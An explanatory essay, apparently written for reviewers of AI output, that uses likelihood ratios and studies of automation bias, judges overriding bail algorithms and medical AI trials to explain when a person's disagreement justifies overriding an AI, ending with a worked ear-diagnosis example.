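On a question with two possible answers, a person's disagreement with the AI is a warning that the AI may be wrong. Suppose she is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. She disagrees with a share *h* of the AI's wrong answers and a share 1 − *h* of its right ones, so her disagreement has a likelihood ratio of *h*/(1 − *h*). When she disagrees, the AI is more likely wrong than right only if this ratio exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), which requires *h* to be greater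 than *a*. Unless she can tell which of her disagreements to trust, she should override the AI only if it is less accurate than she is.

People don't follow this rule. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read short accounts of events such as operations and car accidents, some of which contained lies. Each person saw a verdict from a fictitious lie-detecting AI and then gave a rating. For one group the AI was right 89% of the time, so a person needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 8 to justify overriding it. Laypeople usually detect lies no better than chance, so their disagreement has a ratio of about 1.

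The group would have done best to copy the AI, since they scored 0.76 and the AI alone scored 0.90. The score is the chance that a true account gets a more trusting rating than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. Loconte and colleagues call it accuracy in their discussion, but it isn't the percentage of correct verdicts. People differed most from the AI when it classified an account as a lie with high confidence, perhaps because they were reluctant to call anyone a liar. Those who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies also departed further from its judgments.

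*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found losses like this across many tasks. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, in nearly all of which a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate.

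Two tasks from one of those experiments illustrate the difference:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, a person's disagreement with the AI had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 if her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, and she needed a ratio of 2.7 to justify overriding it. In the bird task, someone who always kept her own answer would have scored 81%, and someone who always took the AI's would have scored 73%. People working with the AI scored 90%, so they must have had some idea of which disagreements to act on. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

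Most of those experiments predate today's generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers on generative systems, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though other features of those experiments might explain that.

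Overrides also have a poor record outside the laboratory. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency alone didn't make a judge look worse. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

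The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They used the facts in the algorithm's data much as their colleagues did, but seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

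A reviewer who wants to override an AI should therefore ask what knowledge she has that the AI lacks. People can also improve results by choosing well between AI answers. In the quiz experiment from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems got 81.7% of questions right, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on each team and just over a third for the people alone. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AI answers.

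### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

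Other experiments found smaller effects. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct first estimate because of its wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked people to identify aircraft and estimated that, when the AI was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer about 18% of the time and cadets at the US military academy at West Point about 8% of the time.

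People who agree with a wrong AI may have made the same mistake without it, so their agreement isn't always automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI's diagnosis was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases if they had seen it and 40.4% if they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rejecting good advice gets less attention than accepting bad advice, but an accurate AI gives people far more opportunities to make the first mistake. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a reviewer sees 19 correct answers for every wrong one. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in about 16% of decisions.

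*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with an AI's in ten sets of data on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time, so overriding it made sense only if the evidence against its answer was more than about 3.3 times as likely to appear when it was wrong as when it was right. People's own answers differed from the AI's in about 27% of the cases it got right and 57% of those it got wrong, a ratio of 2.1. When people then saw the AI's contrary answer, they kept their own in 66% of the cases where the AI was right and 80% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the two gives about 2.5, which is below 3.3, so on average people should have accepted the AI's answer.

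Telling reviewers to trust the AI less would reduce automation bias but make them reject more correct outputs, and telling them to trust it more would do the reverse. Reviewers need better evidence about the particular output to reduce both errors.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can protect her impression from the AI's influence by writing down her own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Reviewers who skip this step may get little help on questions the AI gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI's two best answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a rise that could be chance.

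In Berger and colleagues' procedure, a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. They calculated this by recombining judgements people had already made, so nobody has yet shown that the procedure works as well in a busy clinic. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

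The procedure works by following the AI more often when the AI is right. It is worse at catching the AI's mistakes, because the second person backed a correct colleague against a wrong AI only 47% of the time. It also did worse than AI advice with explanations in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time. A team should find out how good its people are before it lets them break ties.

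Before reading a 40-page proof, a mathematician can write down whether she believes the theorem and where she expects the difficulty to be, even though she can't write a competing proof to compare it with. If the proof gets past the difficult point in one line, she knows to check that line.

### Collecting several independent impressions

Three reviewers with the invented reviewer's rates can provide much more evidence than one. If their errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. When two flag an output and the third doesn't, the ratio is

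$$6 \times 6 \times 0.44 \approx 16$$

That would be enough to override an AI that is right 90% of the time if they had no way to check. When only one of the three flags it, the ratio is about 1.2, because the two who don't flag it almost cancel out the one who does.

If all three reviewers react to the same clumsy sentence, though, their reactions count as one piece of evidence, and the ratio stays near 6. They should record their impressions before talking to one another, and the second reviewer shouldn't know that the first was worried. Choosing reviewers with different training, such as an analyst and an algebraist, also helps.

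### Turning an unexplained worry into a test

A reviewer who feels that a result is wrong but can't say why may not know what to check. The premortem, a method devised by Klein, can help them find possible reasons. As Kahneman and Klein describe it, a team sets out its plan, then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster. Everyone has two minutes to write down why, and a facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, starting with the leader. People seem to produce more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain. The exercise also makes it acceptable to voice doubts that they might otherwise keep to themselves as an organisation commits to a plan.

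A reviewer could run a premortem on an AI's program by imagining that it failed in its first week and listing possible causes, such as an empty file, a customer with two accounts or a clock change. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem but cite no trial showing that it improves decisions. People can also invent reasons why a good program would fail, so a long list shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of error. She should use it to choose what to check.

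If a reviewer's alarms are often right, it is worth finding out what causes them. The interviews that uncovered the neonatal nurses' cues suggest a way to do this:

1. Pick several outputs that bothered her and turned out to be wrong.
2. Go through each one with her, asking what she noticed, what she had expected and what would have reassured her.
3. Write down the possible cues and turn each into a question that anyone could answer.
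4. Try the questions on outputs that played no part in the interviews, both right and wrong.
5. Keep the ones that separate right from wrong, and let a program ask them where possible.

The fourth step matters because people can't reliably explain their own judgements, so the cue someone names may not be the one they use. Suppose a data analyst often feels uneasy about AI-written reports, and interviews suggest that she reacts to totals that are slightly too small. The explicit test might be to count the rows before and after the program merges two tables. A computer can run that test on every report. Her remaining alarms may then be less informative than before, because the test already uses some of the same evidence.

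### Choosing a check that fits the worry

A real check finds only some errors. A check that would find a share *s* of possible errors is worth doing when *psL* is greater than its cost *c*, where *p* is the chance of an error and *L* is the loss it would cause. Suppose an output has a 40% chance of an error that would lose £1,000. Rereading it costs £20 and would find a fifth of the errors, for an expected net gain of £60. A test aimed at the likely fault costs £50 and would find four-fifths, for an expected net gain of £270.

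| What bothers the reviewer | A check that fits |
|---|---|
| A reference supports the argument too neatly | Look it up and read the relevant passage |
| A proof swaps a limit and a length | Try the same step on the row of semicircles |
| A program seems too short for its job | Run it on empty, repeated and extreme inputs |
| A diagnosis doesn't fit the patient | Examine the patient or order a test the AI hasn't seen |
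| Nothing she can name | Ask a second reviewer, or work out one part from scratch |

People also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem. Across all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, however, explanations made no significant difference.

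### The case against making everyone think harder

Requiring reviewers to deliberate on every output takes time, even when the output is correct. If a reviewer spends five extra minutes on each of 1,000 outputs and catches two more errors, each extra error caught takes about 42 hours. The added time may not improve accuracy at all, as with the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers. Deliberation can also interfere with skill, as it seems to have done when experienced doctors read a full list of features before diagnosing a skin disease.

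This is a good argument against making reviewers deliberate about everything, but a weaker one against checks that bring in new evidence, such as running a program or examining a patient. A team can limit the extra work by requiring checks only for flagged outputs and a small random sample of the rest, which shows what reviewers miss. It can also test the rule by applying it to a random half of the flagged outputs and comparing how many errors get through in each half.

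### When to measure again

A reviewer's rates describe her performance on a particular kind of output from a particular system. She needs to be tested again when the model changes, because the new one may make different mistakes and will probably have a different accuracy, which changes every threshold above. Gaube and colleagues warn that performance can also drift while a system is in use, so a team shouldn't wait for a new version before retesting. She also needs a new test when the task changes, since skill at one task often doesn't carry over to another.

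When an AI improves from 90% to 99% accuracy, the likelihood ratio needed to override it rises from 9 to 99. A reviewer can easily overlook the improvement because it is good news, and if she keeps her old habits, she will override the AI too often. She may also get worse at noticing errors. Kahn and colleagues quote a review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

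Finally, a reviewer can get out of practice. Berger and colleagues cite concerns that relying on AI advice erodes people's skill. A reviewer who sees every case with the AI's answer attached should still judge some without it, so that she notices any decline in her judgment. Ordinary feedback may not be enough to keep her alert. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians struggled to learn from treatment results that contradicted an AI's classification of their patients.

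### A disputed ear diagnosis

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) showed 13 hospital doctors 100 pictures taken inside the ear. The doctors typically spent three seconds on each picture, so they relied largely on first impressions. An AI got the main diagnosis right on 95 of the pictures. The doctors' own diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. When they saw the pictures again three months later with the AI's answers, they adopted its diagnosis in 395 of those cases and rejected it in 104. They were right in 33 of the 104.

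The AI was wrong in 65 assessments (5 pictures × 13 doctors) and right in 1,235. The doctors therefore rejected at least 33 of the 65 wrong diagnoses and at most 71 of the 1,235 right ones, so a rejection had a likelihood ratio of at least 9. The ratio could be as high as about 17 because, with three possible diagnoses, the doctor and the AI may sometimes both have been wrong. Both figures are below the 19 needed to override an AI that is right 95% of the time.

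Suppose a doctor at that hospital glances at a picture and writes down "hole in the eardrum" before opening the AI's report. The AI has diagnosed fluid behind an intact eardrum. She looks again and still sees a hole. With the lower ratio, the odds that the AI is wrong rise from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%. If she overrode it now, she would probably be replacing a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

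A quick test would still be well worth doing to avoid the wrong treatment. The ratio of 9 is very uncertain because it depends on only five pictures that the AI got wrong, but even if the true ratio were 2, the chance of error would be nearly 10%.

She asks herself what bothers her and settles on a dark patch that could be either a hole or a thin, sunken piece of eardrum. A colleague might be fooled by the same picture, so she chooses tympanometry instead, a test that varies the air pressure in the ear canal and estimates the volume of air in front of the eardrum. A hole usually makes that volume larger, because it adds the space behind the eardrum.

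Suppose the test shows a large volume in 90% of ears with a hole and 5% of ears with fluid and no hole. A large volume then has a likelihood ratio of 18. The test doesn't depend on how the picture looks, so she can multiply the odds again. The volume is large, which makes the odds that the AI is wrong 162 to 19, or about 90%, so she overrides the AI and records a hole in the eardrum. A normal volume would have lowered the chance of error to about 5%, and she would have accepted the AI's diagnosis.
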